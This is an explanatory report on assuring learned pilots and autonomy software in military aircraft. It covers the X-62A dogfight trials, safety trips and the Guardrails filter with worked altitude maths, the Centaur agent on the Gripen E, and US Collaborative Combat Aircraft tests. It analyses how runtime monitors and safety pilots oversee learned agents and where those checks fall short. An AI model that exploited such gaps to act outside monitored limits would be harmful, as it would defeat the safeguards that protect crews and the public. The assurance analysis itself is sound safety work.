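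Taxiing remains a standard test problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes the joined generator and controller from Katz and colleagues among its benchmarks. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built an image generator whose free variables stand for physical conditions such as lighting, so that a guarantee covers a stated range of those conditions. With 50,000 parameters, it reproduced runway images more accurately than the 232,000-parameter generator from 2021.

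The researchers tested their verification method on a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, using 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images from an existing image generator. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. The best earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The new method decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failing run in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours of computing on specialised processors. When the researchers used colour images and their own generator, 1,825 cells were still undecided after 550 hours.

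These guarantees still apply only to generated images. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators only on simulated frames, and they say there is no formal guarantee that a generator accurately represents the camera it replaces.

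## Learned pilots in crewed fighters: the X-62A and the Gripen E

The aircraft in Assured Autonomy's live trials only had to taxi, and its learned component only estimated a position. Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that began in 2019, used learned software to fly a fighter in dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft within sight of each other. The agents (trained programs that make the pilot's decisions) fought first in a simulator and later in the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing used an agent called Centaur to fly a Gripen E in simulated long-range fights.

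Both projects used learned agents for tactics, where correct behaviour is hardest to specify. For safety, they relied on monitors, conventional flight software and a pilot in the cockpit rather than on evidence that the agents would behave well.

### How the AlphaDogfight agents learned

ACE opened with a simulated competition between eight teams, the AlphaDogfight Trials, which finished in August 2020. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second to one from Heron Systems. Each simulated F-16 had a gun zone, a cone two degrees wide that reached from 500 to 3,000 feet in front of its nose. An opponent inside the zone at a distance of d feet lost health at a rate of

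D = (3000 − d)/2500 per second.

A second at a range of 500 feet therefore did one unit of damage, and a second at 1,750 feet did half a unit. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or its altitude fell below 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

Fifty times a second, the agent received the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft and set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. Reinforcement learning needs rewards to learn from, and damage alone provides too few. The gun zone is only about 105 feet across at its far end, so an untrained agent hardly ever gets an opponent into it. Lockheed's engineers added intermediate rewards with advice from fighter pilots. One was a penalty for the angle θ, in degrees, between the aircraft's nose and the opponent:

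r = −(θ/180)^(4/9).

The exponent increases the reward for reducing an already small angle. Cutting the angle from 10 degrees to 1 raises the agent's reward by about 0.18, compared with 0.05 if the penalty were proportional to the angle.

The training method, called soft actor-critic, also gave a bonus for variety. It searched for the policy π that maximised the expected sum of

r_t + αH(π(· | s_t))

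over the fight, where r_t is the reward at step t and H, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the choice of action is in state s_t. The constant α sets the size of the bonus. Without such a bonus, an agent can settle on the first manoeuvre that works and never find a better one.

Lockheed trained three policies this way. One maneuvered for a controlling position behind the opponent. The other two attacked from any side, including head-on, and differed mainly in how much extra reward they earned for close shots. A fourth network, the selector, chose between the three policies ten times a second. Training took up to a month for each policy and up to a week for the selector. The agent started against easy scripted opponents, and once it was winning more than it lost, the engineers added earlier versions of the agent and imitations of rival teams' entries. They used thirty opponents besides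 self-play and scheduled the difficult ones more often.

The agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0 in the simulator. An agent with only a 55% chance of winning each fight would still win five in a row 5% of the time, so the score supports only a modest claim about how the agent compares with that one pilot. Pope and colleagues also tested the version they entered in the final in 300 evaluation fights against three other agents. It won 191, lost 57 and drew 52.

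### What the simulator left out

The results for low flying are more useful for assurance than the 5–0 score. The limit was 1,000 feet, and the engineers penalised the agent for descending below about 1,300. In the 300 evaluation fights, the version they entered never hit the limit, but a nearly identical version with one day less training hit it three times despite the penalty. On a real aircraft, that would be one crash in every hundred fights.

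Pope and colleagues also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. They suspected that the chips rounded numbers differently. The differences were around one part in a million, but they accumulated at fifty decisions a second, and sometimes an agent lost a fight on one chip that it would have won on another. A frozen network is therefore predictable only on fixed hardware, and a test result applies only to the combination of network and processor that was tested. The team sensibly dealt with the differences by cutting inputs to six decimal places and commands to two.

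The largest gap was that the simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, with no sensor noise and no moments when the opponent was out of view. Pope and colleagues listed imperfect information among the features to add before the agent could be used in a full-size aircraft.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

In December 2022 EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each loaded an agent onto the X-62A, which then flew over Edwards Air Force Base in California. The opponents and weapons were still simulated, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DARPA had planned to test on smaller aircraft first, but skipped that stage and estimated that this saved at least a year. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, reported no major problems and "some differences" from the simulated results.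 He did not describe the differences, although they are direct evidence of the distribution shift between the simulator and the aircraft.

The X-62A first flew against a crewed opponent in 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives official totals of 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in less than a year. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres against a crewed F-16 and progressed to nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart, and a safety pilot would have had almost no time to recognise a bad decision and take over.

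During the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent. Kohler does not report how many engagements there were or who won. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the X-62A as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. His flight was a sign of official confidence.

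### The safety trips

The Test Pilot School could put unproven agents in the X-62A because the aircraft was designed for unproven controllers. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, and the school has used it to test new control schemes for more than two decades. A system of *safety trips* monitors over 200 limits during an experiment. As the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the system was proven in the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022.

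*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of what such a system may monitor, including airspeed, roll rate, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, the load on the airframe, and how far and how fast the control surfaces move. The limits are tighter than the F-16's own safe flight limits, which leaves the safety pilot some room to recover.

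This is a simple form of runtime assurance, because the monitor works without information about why the agent chose a manoeuvre. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot in ACE, told The Air Current that after the monitor trips, things still look bad for a moment and then slowly improve. He called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that every test flight had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

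Gray's claim is plausible, but it applies to the agent, the trips and the pilot together. Limits on an aircraft's own motion also cannot rule out a collision, because two aircraft can each be well within their limits for speed, roll and load while flying straight at each other. Hobbs and colleagues planned a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another, and they assigned collision avoidance to a separate filter and the safety pilot.

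### What 21 flights can support

Suppose that all 21 flights were free of failures and that each had the same independent chance p of a failure. By the same reasoning as for the 3/n bound, setting (1 − p)^21 equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133.

That is about 13% per flight, or roughly one failure in every seven or eight flights.

Even the 13% bound is optimistic, because the flights were not identical. Several developers supplied agents, the manoeuvres became harder, and the software changed by an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. A strict assessor would count only the flights of the final version, which would raise the bound to 63% if that version flew three times, or 95% if it flew once.

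What the flights test also depends on what counts as a failure. If a failure means losing the aircraft, they test the whole arrangement, including the trips and the safety pilot. If it means that the agent did something unsafe, an assessor needs to know how often the agent came close to a limit. The unused safety switch does not show how often this happened, because trips are automatic, and Kohler gives no count of them.

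Kohler writes that the X-62A proved that non-deterministic AI can be used safely in aerospace. That claim is fair for flight testing on this aircraft, since it rests mainly on the long record of the safety trips. It is little evidence that an agent would be safe in an aircraft without them. The Air Force is also buying uncrewed combat aircraft for service, and these have no pilot on board to take control after a trip.

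### Guardrails and the safe set

A safety trip ends the manoeuvre, which is acceptable in a test, but a fighter that breaks off whenever it nears a limit would be easy to beat. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that switch to a prepared safety manoeuvre from filters, which change the controller's commands only as much as safety requires. One of the team's aims was to carry out the first flight test of a filter on a full-size aircraft.

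*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports X-62A flight tests of Guardrails, a filter that mixes the pilot's command with one from a backup manoeuvre. The backup's share grows as the aircraft gets closer to danger.

Let x be the state of the aircraft, which here means its position, altitude, orientation, roll rate and load factor (the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity, or g). Engineers write each limit as a function h(x) that is at least zero while the aircraft respects the limit. For an altitude floor,

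h(x) = H − H_min,

where H is the altitude and H_min is the floor. Checking h alone is not enough. An aircraft in a steep dive 50 feet above the floor still has a positive h, but nothing can stop it from crossing.

Guardrails therefore predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began immediately. Write φ(t, x) for the state that the aircraft would reach after t seconds of the backup, starting from x. The prediction covers the next T seconds. By then the aircraft should have reached a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as level flight above the floor. A second function, h_b, is at least zero in such conditions. The filter computes

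h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of h(φ(t, x)) }.

The first term checks that the manoeuvre ends in a sustainable state, and the second is the smallest margin during the manoeuvre. The safe set S contains every state with h_I(x) ≥ 0, meaning every state from which the aircraft could start the backup manoeuvre immediately and complete it safely.

An aircraft in S can always stay there. After one second of the backup, it is simply one second further along a path that the filter has already found to be safe, and at the end of the path it can hold its condition. So there is at least one command that keeps it in S at every moment. The filter combines that command, u_b, with the one that the pilot or agent wants, u_d:

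u = (1 − λ)u_d + λu_b, with λ = e^(−β max{0, h_I(x)}).

The blend parameter λ is close to 0 when the margin is large, so the pilot's command passes through almost unchanged. At the edge of S, where h_I = 0, λ equals 1 and only the backup acts. Since the backup keeps the aircraft inside S and the blend changes smoothly, the aircraft cannot cross the edge. A larger value of the constant β makes the backup take over later and more sharply.

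This design avoids a problem with earlier filters. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) developed a filter that finds the safe command closest to the desired one, and tested it in simulation. They note that common ways of adding command limits, such as a maximum roll rate, lose the formal guarantee. In Guardrails, the backup already respects those limits, and a weighted average of two permitted commands is also permitted. Guardrails also needs less computing because it predicts a single path and doesn't have to calculate how small changes in the aircraft's state would alter that path.

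### An altitude floor, worked through

Take a floor of 18,700 feet, which is the one in the flight tests, and a simple backup manoeuvre in which the aircraft pulls up at 2 g with its wings level until it stops descending. It flies at a constant V = 600 feet per second. In the simplified model that Singletary and colleagues give for flight with level wings, altitude H and pitch angle θ change as

dH/dt = V sin θ  
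dθ/dt = (g/V)(N − cos θ),

where g is 32.2 feet per second squared and N is the load factor. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating gives the height that the aircraft loses when it pulls out of a dive of angle γ:

loss = (V²/g) ln[(N − cos γ)/(N − 1)].

In a 20-degree dive with N = 2, the aircraft loses 11,180 × ln(1.060), or about 655 feet, during a recovery that takes about six seconds. It must therefore start to pull up by 19,355 feet, so an alarm that went off at the floor would be too late.

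Suppose the pilot now pushes the nose down with a command of 0.5 g, and β is 0.005 per foot. The table gives the filter's response at several altitudes in the same 20-degree dive. Each row is a separate snapshot, because in flight the filter's corrections would make the dive shallower.

| Altitude (feet) | Height above floor (feet) | Margin h_I after pull-up (feet) | λ | Blended command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
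| 21,000 | 2,300 | 1,645 | 0.00 | 0.5 g |
| 20,000 | 1,300 | 645 | 0.04 | 0.6 g |
| 19,600 | 900 | 245 | 0.29 | 0.9 g |
| 19,400 | 700 | 45 | 0.80 | 1.7 g |
| 19,355 | 655 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 g |

The safe set depends on dive angle as well as altitude. Pulling up from a 10-degree dive takes only about 170 feet, so at 19,400 feet the margin would be about 530 feet and the filter would hardly act. Pulling up from a 30-degree dive takes about 1,400 feet, so an aircraft at 19,400 feet would already be too low to pull up in time.

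### Guardrails in flight

Singletary and colleagues completed 14 test points over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot, not a learned agent, flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn, which can keep the aircraft away from an altitude limit and from a geofence, a boundary on the map that it must not cross.

In the altitude test, the pilot climbed towards a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descended towards the floor. The aircraft stayed between them, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In the first geofence test, the filter turned the aircraft until it flew alongside the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the boundary, and the filter cancelled most of the command. The hardest test combined a geofence, an altitude floor and load factor limits,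 which the pilot repeatedly tried to violate for ten minutes.

The researchers report a 100% success rate, but the measured load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The filter restricted only the commanded load factor, to between 0.2 and 4 g, and the aircraft overshot the command because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. A small safety margin could fix this. In the altitude tests, the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, because control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. The researchers could have reduced this motion by giving the backup more authority, but they chose to leave the pilot more control.

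Fourteen test points without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 19% on the failure rate per point, so the statistics are as weak as those for ACE. The tests are still better evidence than this bound implies, because a pilot who deliberately tries to exceed a limit exercises the filter on every attempt, while an ordinary flight may never come near one. There is also a mathematical reason to expect the filter to work in states that nobody tested. Singletary is also chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops such filters, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

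The result may not carry over to a learned agent. If an agent trained without the filter is flown with it, its commands will stop having their usual effect near a limit, a distribution shift caused by the filter. The agent might respond by commanding still harder turns, which could make the bobbing worse. In theory the aircraft would remain in the safe set, but it might fight badly there. Hobbs and colleagues proposed flying one network trained with the filter and another trained without it, which would be a good way to test this.

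### What a filter leaves open

The guarantee covers only the limits that engineers wrote down. An agent can stay within its altitude band and still turn its tail to an opponent, chase a decoy or run out of fuel. Good tactics are the reason for using a learned agent, but a filter provides no evidence about them. The filter may even interfere with those tactics, since a winning manoeuvre sometimes passes close to a limit. Singletary and colleagues found that Guardrails began to act rather far from the floor, which would reduce a fighter's usable airspace.

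Wrong sensor data is more dangerous. If the altimeter in the worked example reads 700 feet too high, the filter applies the full pull-up at an indicated 19,355 feet, when the aircraft is really at 18,655 feet and already below the floor. It then sinks another 655 feet before it levels off. The guarantee fails even though every step of the calculation is correct. If the filter and the agent use the same faulty measurement, they will fail together. Hobbs and colleagues list loss of satellite positioning and loss of sensing among the possible causes of two aircraft coming too close together or one leaving its permitted airspace.

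The model can also omit an important limit. Singletary and colleagues treated the aircraft as a point, ignored wind, and included no equation for changes in airspeed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and they suggest limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. If an aircraft becomes too slow, its wings cannot produce the load that the backup requires, so it may be unable to fly the predicted escape. The tests also did not include a limit for collisions with other aircraft, which would require the filter to predict where a second pilot is about to go.

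### Flights with a real sensor

The AlphaDogfight agents had perfect information, and newer flights have begun to remove that advantage. In April 2026 an agent flew the X-62A towards a live T-38 jet trainer, using data from an infrared sensor in a pod on the aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 successful intercepts in eight flights. These tests are an advance in realism, but the company does not give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. Even with 27 successes in 27 attempts, the upper bound on the chance of failure would be about 10%.

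The Test Pilot School ran a second set of tests in the same month, with an agent from another supplier and "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that the user sets. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* announces these tests but does not report how often the rules intervened or whether they ever failed. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that by July 2026 the Air Force had modified other F-16s for agents to fly, in addition to the experimental X-62A, and had begun piloted flights and autonomy tests of them.

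### Centaur on the Gripen E

Saab and Helsing installed Centaur, an AI agent, in a Gripen E, which is a production fighter rather than an experimental aircraft. They announced that it had made three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The task was combat beyond visual range, in which pilots find each other with sensors and fire missiles from long range. Taylor (2025), in *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter*, reports the companies' account that Centaur learned by self-play reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by fighting copies of itself, and that a safety pilot was there to take over.

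On the third flight, Centaur faced a Gripen D with a human crew. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that Centaur manoeuvred the Gripen E and signalled to its pilot when to fire simulated missiles. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs they cut off the data from the supporting command-and-control aircraft. Cutting the data was a useful test because a real opponent would try to do the same. The companies did not publish scores for any of the runs.

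Accounts of the flights conflict. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* states that the first two took place in a simulator and that on the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. But according to Jennings's *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*, Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told reporters that a Gripen E took off with the agent on board on 28 May. Saab's announcement, in EDR Magazine's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* (2025), states that the aircraft gave control to Centaur. Nilsson and the announcement are closer to the events, and Shephard may have mistaken earlier flights against simulated opponents for simulated flights. The difference matters for assurance because a pilot who carries out each command by hand can refuse a bad one before it takes effect.

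Antoine Bordes of Helsing estimated that Centaur had gained about 50 pilot years of experience in a few hours of simulation, and said that the ability to change and update the model was one of the project's main successes. Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* quotes him and reports that the Swedish government paid for the work and that Saab owns 5% of Helsing. The simulated years do not count towards a failure-free record, even in the simulator, because they are practice and much of it consists of losing. Frequent updates also restart the count of clean flights, and even three clean flights of an unchanged agent would only put an upper bound of 63% on its failure rate per flight.

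### What separating the software assures

Saab designed the Gripen E to keep mission software separate from flight-critical software. The flight-critical software keeps the aircraft controllable. It reads the stick and motion sensors many times a second, moves the control surfaces and prevents manoeuvres that would stall the aircraft or overload its structure. Mission autonomy software such as Centaur decides where the aircraft should go and what it should do, and sends commands across a defined interface.

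In a typical design of this sort, each program has its own memory and a reserved share of processor time. If the agent crashes, gets stuck in a loop or produces nonsense, it cannot overwrite the flight control program or slow it down. The flight control program can also reject out-of-range commands. If an agent commands a 12 g turn from an aircraft limited to 9 g, the flight controls deliver at most 9 g, whatever the reason for the command.

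The main benefit of the Gripen E's design is that engineers can update the agent without verifying the flight controls again. Saab advertises the aircraft's ability to take rapid software updates "without disregarding safety requirements", and the Centaur project flew about six months after preparations began. By contrast, Kohler counts over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software on the X-62A. TWZ reports that Saab considers it an advantage not to need an experimental aircraft or military test ranges. This saves time and money, but the X-62A's safety trips are a good reason to use an experimental aircraft.

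Separation does not make the agent's decisions right. The flight controls will carry out a command to descend at 10 degrees whether the aircraft is at 20,000 feet or 500 feet above the sea. They will also carry out a smooth turn into another aircraft's path or a course across a national border, because none of these commands would break a limit on speed, load or angle of attack. Catching such errors requires a terrain map, a collision monitor, a geofence or an alert pilot.

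Software is flight-critical if its failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, so an agent that can fly an aircraft into the sea is flight-critical unless something independent would stop it. The safety pilot provided that protection on the Centaur flights. If Saab moved the same agent to an uncrewed aircraft, the separation between flight-critical and other software would be just as strong, but a bad decision by the agent could now destroy the aircraft. Engineers would have to add trusted protection against each such decision or assure the agent itself to a much higher standard.

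Helsing plans to use Centaur on the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat aircraft it is developing with the sensor maker Hensoldt (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomous combat aircraft to be developed by HENSOLDT and Helsing*).

Weapons need separate treatment because an agent that suggests a shot at the wrong aircraft does not endanger its own aircraft, so a safety analysis of the flight controls would never find the error. In the 2025 flights, the pilot received the suggestion and made the decision. At long range, however, the pilot cannot check the target by eye. The pilot and the agent depend on the same sensor tracks, so a false track could mislead both.

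### The pilot as a safeguard

In November 2026 Saab announced that it had flown its own agent on the Gripen E, again in trials of long-range combat. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* describes a "pilot academy" in which Saab trains and evaluates agents in simulation before they fly. Saab argued that developing agents in-house gives it full control over how they work and how it verifies them, according to NewsInfo.Ru's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, which relays a report by the trade publication FlightGlobal. That control is useful to Saab, but an outside assessor would need to see the test results, which the company's announcement did not include. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab nevertheless expects operational testing or use within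 months.

Operational use would change the pilot's job. A safety pilot on a test flight has little to do except watch the agent, with a plan for each manoeuvre and a control room following along. An agent in service is meant to free the pilot from this monitoring. Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, told reporters that Centaur frees up "brain power" for other things. DARPA had the same aim in ACE, where the pilot would manage the wider battle while the agent fought. Its researchers put sensors in the cockpits of L-29 jet trainers to measure pilots' physical responses and help gauge how far the pilots trust an agent.

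Pilots who trust the agent too little will keep checking it, so it will save them no work, while those who trust it too much may not notice a bad decision in time. At a closing speed like the one in the 2023 dogfights, they would have about a second to react. An incident-free record with a dedicated safety pilot is therefore no substitute for tests with a busy one. Saab could run such tests in a simulator by giving pilots a full workload, inserting errors into the agent's behaviour, and measuring how many they catch and how quickly.

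## The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside its crewed fighters through its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. Unlike the X-62A and the Gripen E, these jets carry no safety pilot to take over from a misbehaving agent. A pilot in a nearby fighter gives a jet a task, such as guarding a patch of airspace, and the jet's software works out how to do it. FlightGlobal (2026) reports that the first version, Increment 1, will initially be limited to firing air-to-air weapons and exchanging orders and sensor data with crewed aircraft.

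In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A began flight tests that October. Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025) describes a plan in which the makers run their own tests, evaluators at Edwards Air Force Base assess the aircraft independently, and the Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada works out how to use the aircraft. By December 2026 the Air Force had ordered both aircraft into production, and each had fired a missile at a virtual target.

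### A common interface for rival software

Like the Gripen E, each jet keeps its mission autonomy software separate from a lower layer, called flight autonomy, that flies the aircraft and handles take-off and landing. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a government-owned standard for how the two layers exchange information. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* gives the standard's main purpose as avoiding dependence on a single supplier.

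Suppose a fighter pilot orders a jet to guard an area. The mission software might choose a patrol pattern and send a heading, altitude and speed to the flight software, which moves the control surfaces accordingly. A rival firm's mission software might choose a different pattern but would send its commands in the same format. Taylor (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*, reports one early benefit from the laboratory: replacing the human operator's interface used to take four months and now takes under five hours.

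A common interface makes the software interchangeable, but evidence that it works on one aircraft doesn't automatically apply to another. The Air Force has six mission software suppliers under contract and two aircraft, which gives twelve possible pairs. The aircraft differ in how quickly they turn and climb, so a manoeuvre that works on one may fail on the other. Even a change of graphics processor could alter the result of a fight in the AlphaDogfight Trials. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that the aircraft makers are responsible for integrating the two layers, so they have the job of checking each pair.

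As on the Gripen E, separating mission software from flight software does not stop the flight software from carrying out a bad command. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* therefore goes too far in claiming that suppliers can update mission software without worrying about the aircraft's safety.

### Which functions are learned

When they announced the 2026 tests, neither the Air Force nor the companies said which functions are learned. The mission software comes from Shield AI (Hivemind), Collins Aerospace (Sidekick) and Anduril (Lattice). Their public descriptions list abilities, such as rerouting around a no-fly zone or coordinating tactics with other aircraft. A conventional search algorithm can also reroute an aircraft, so readers cannot tell from these descriptions how the software works. The omission is partly deliberate, since officials at first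 withheld even the suppliers' names for security reasons.

FlightGlobal notes that Hivemind flew the X-62A in the 2023 dogfights, which used learned agents. This makes a learned component on the YFQ-44A plausible. But the Hivemind name covers software that has flown on more than 15 kinds of aircraft, and the versions may not all contain the same neural networks.

The clearest public statement about learning concerns the XQ-58, a drone that testers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida use as a stand-in for CCAs. They fly two of them. According to Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* (2026), the drones' agents have ranged from handwritten rules to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network serves as the policy. The tests progressed from basic navigation to long-range interceptions, then to an exercise in which an F-15E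 and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58s. The agents had to request permission before each simulated shot.

The flight software appears to be mostly conventional code. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, described it in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026) as closely tied to "flight and safety critical software", though he did not rule out learned parts. Without a breakdown of both layers, an outsider cannot tell how much of either aircraft conventional assurance could cover.

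### The Navy's target drones

The US Navy wants similar aircraft for its carriers and has tested Hivemind on the BQM-177A, a target drone that imitates a cruise missile. Naval Aviation News' *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (2025) describes flights by two of these drones off California on 5 August 2025. One tested new control laws, which turn high-level commands into flight control inputs, and the other added some autonomous behaviours.

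On 11 December, two BQM-177As flew together under Hivemind. A simulated F/A-18 fighter ordered them to defend patrol areas, and they responded when two simulated enemy aircraft approached. Southern Maryland News Net's report on the test gives no count of interceptions or mistakes. Testing this way is a cheap and fairly safe way to find faults, because the Navy can afford to lose a target drone and the drones cannot collide with simulated aircraft. However, a simulated enemy does only what its programmers thought of, and a target drone handles differently from a combat jet.

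### First flights under mission software

General Atomics announced on 12 February 2026 that Sidekick had controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours. An operator on the ground sent commands, which the software interpreted and the aircraft carried out "with high accuracy", according to the company, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). General Atomics did not define accuracy or say how many commands the operator sent.

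The YFQ-44A followed on 24 February. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* relays Anduril's account of the flight. The aircraft took off and flew to a set point, where Hivemind took over and worked through test cards, which are short scripts of tasks. Anduril then switched to Lattice in mid-air and repeated the tests before the aircraft landed. Taylor (2026) reports in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* that Hivemind's tests included changes to the mission in flight.

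Repeating the test cards was a good idea. Two suppliers' software flew the same tasks on the same aircraft on the same day, which rules out most other explanations for a difference between them. But the companies published no scores, so outsiders learned only that switching the software worked.

Helfrich said that Hivemind and Sidekick both performed as they had in simulation, though engineers were still learning how to account for wind and wind shear (a sudden change in wind over a short distance). Even something as ordinary as wind can be a distribution shift for software that developers refined in a simulator.

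### The crash of 6 April

On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was lost. Defense Daily's *GA-ASI Lays Out No Date for Resumption Of YFQ-42A Flights After Mishap* reports that General Atomics paused its flight tests, and that the aircraft was one of several built to represent the production model. According to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, the company blamed an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics changed the software and resumed flying after safety reviews. Its president later said the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot designed for this prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

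The centre of gravity is the point at which an aircraft would balance. Engineers find it by averaging the positions of the parts, with heavier parts counting for more:

x = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)/(w₁ + w₂ + …),

where w is the weight of each part and x is its distance from the nose. Take a hypothetical jet that weighs 4,000 pounds empty and balances 12 feet from the nose. It carries 1,500 pounds of fuel, centred 13 feet from the nose. Its total weight is 5,500 pounds, and it balances at 12.27 feet. If the autopilot leaves out the fuel, it will underestimate the weight by 1,500 pounds and place the balance point about three inches too far forward.

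Both errors are dangerous near the ground. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft's minimum flying speed grows with the square root of its weight. The hypothetical jet needs √(5,500/4,000) = 1.17 times the speed its autopilot is set up for, and it might try to climb while still too slow.

The centre of gravity also affects how strongly the nose responds to the controls. In a simple model of a stable aircraft, the response is inversely proportional to the distance between the centre of gravity and the neutral point, which is further back. If the neutral point is 12.6 feet from the nose, the autopilot uses a distance of 0.6 feet when the true distance is 0.33 feet. A given movement of the controls then changes the angle of the wings to the oncoming air about 1.8 times as much as the autopilot calculates, so the autopilot may overcorrect. General Atomics did not say which figure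 was wrong in the real aircraft, or by how much.

The company mentioned no learned component, and this kind of calculation does not need one. The mission software was probably not in control, because the YFQ-42A takes off under its flight software. Conventional software therefore most likely caused the loss of the aircraft.

The crash, in which the autopilot misjudged the aircraft's weight, shows that the engineered flight software needs evidence of its own. Arguments for tolerating an unproven mission agent usually rely on a trusted layer underneath it, but here that layer was itself new, and even a perfect agent could not have compensated for the autopilot's error. The crash does not show that learned software is safer, because flight software runs from take-off to landing on every flight, while mission software has controlled only parts of some flights and so has had fewer chances to fail.

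The repair is a point in favour of conventional software, because General Atomics could name the faulty calculation and change it without retraining anything.

### Exercises as operational tests

In July the YFQ-44A became the first CCA to fire a missile. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, reports that the missile was an inert AIM-120 and the target was digital. A human gave the order to fire. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that Lattice software found the target and calculated the interception. The test showed that the aircraft could release a missile and pass it data. Because there was no physical target, the test could not show whether the software would pick out the right aircraft in a crowded sky.

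Later that month the Experimental Operations Unit took CCAs to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for a multi-day exercise. A photograph in Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* shows an airman from the unit refuelling a YFQ-44A there on 21 July. MeriTalk, citing the Air Force, reports that the unit flew multiple sorties, worked with crewed aircraft in the local airspace and ran simulated combat scenarios. The Air Force did not report how many sorties succeeded or how often people had to intervene.

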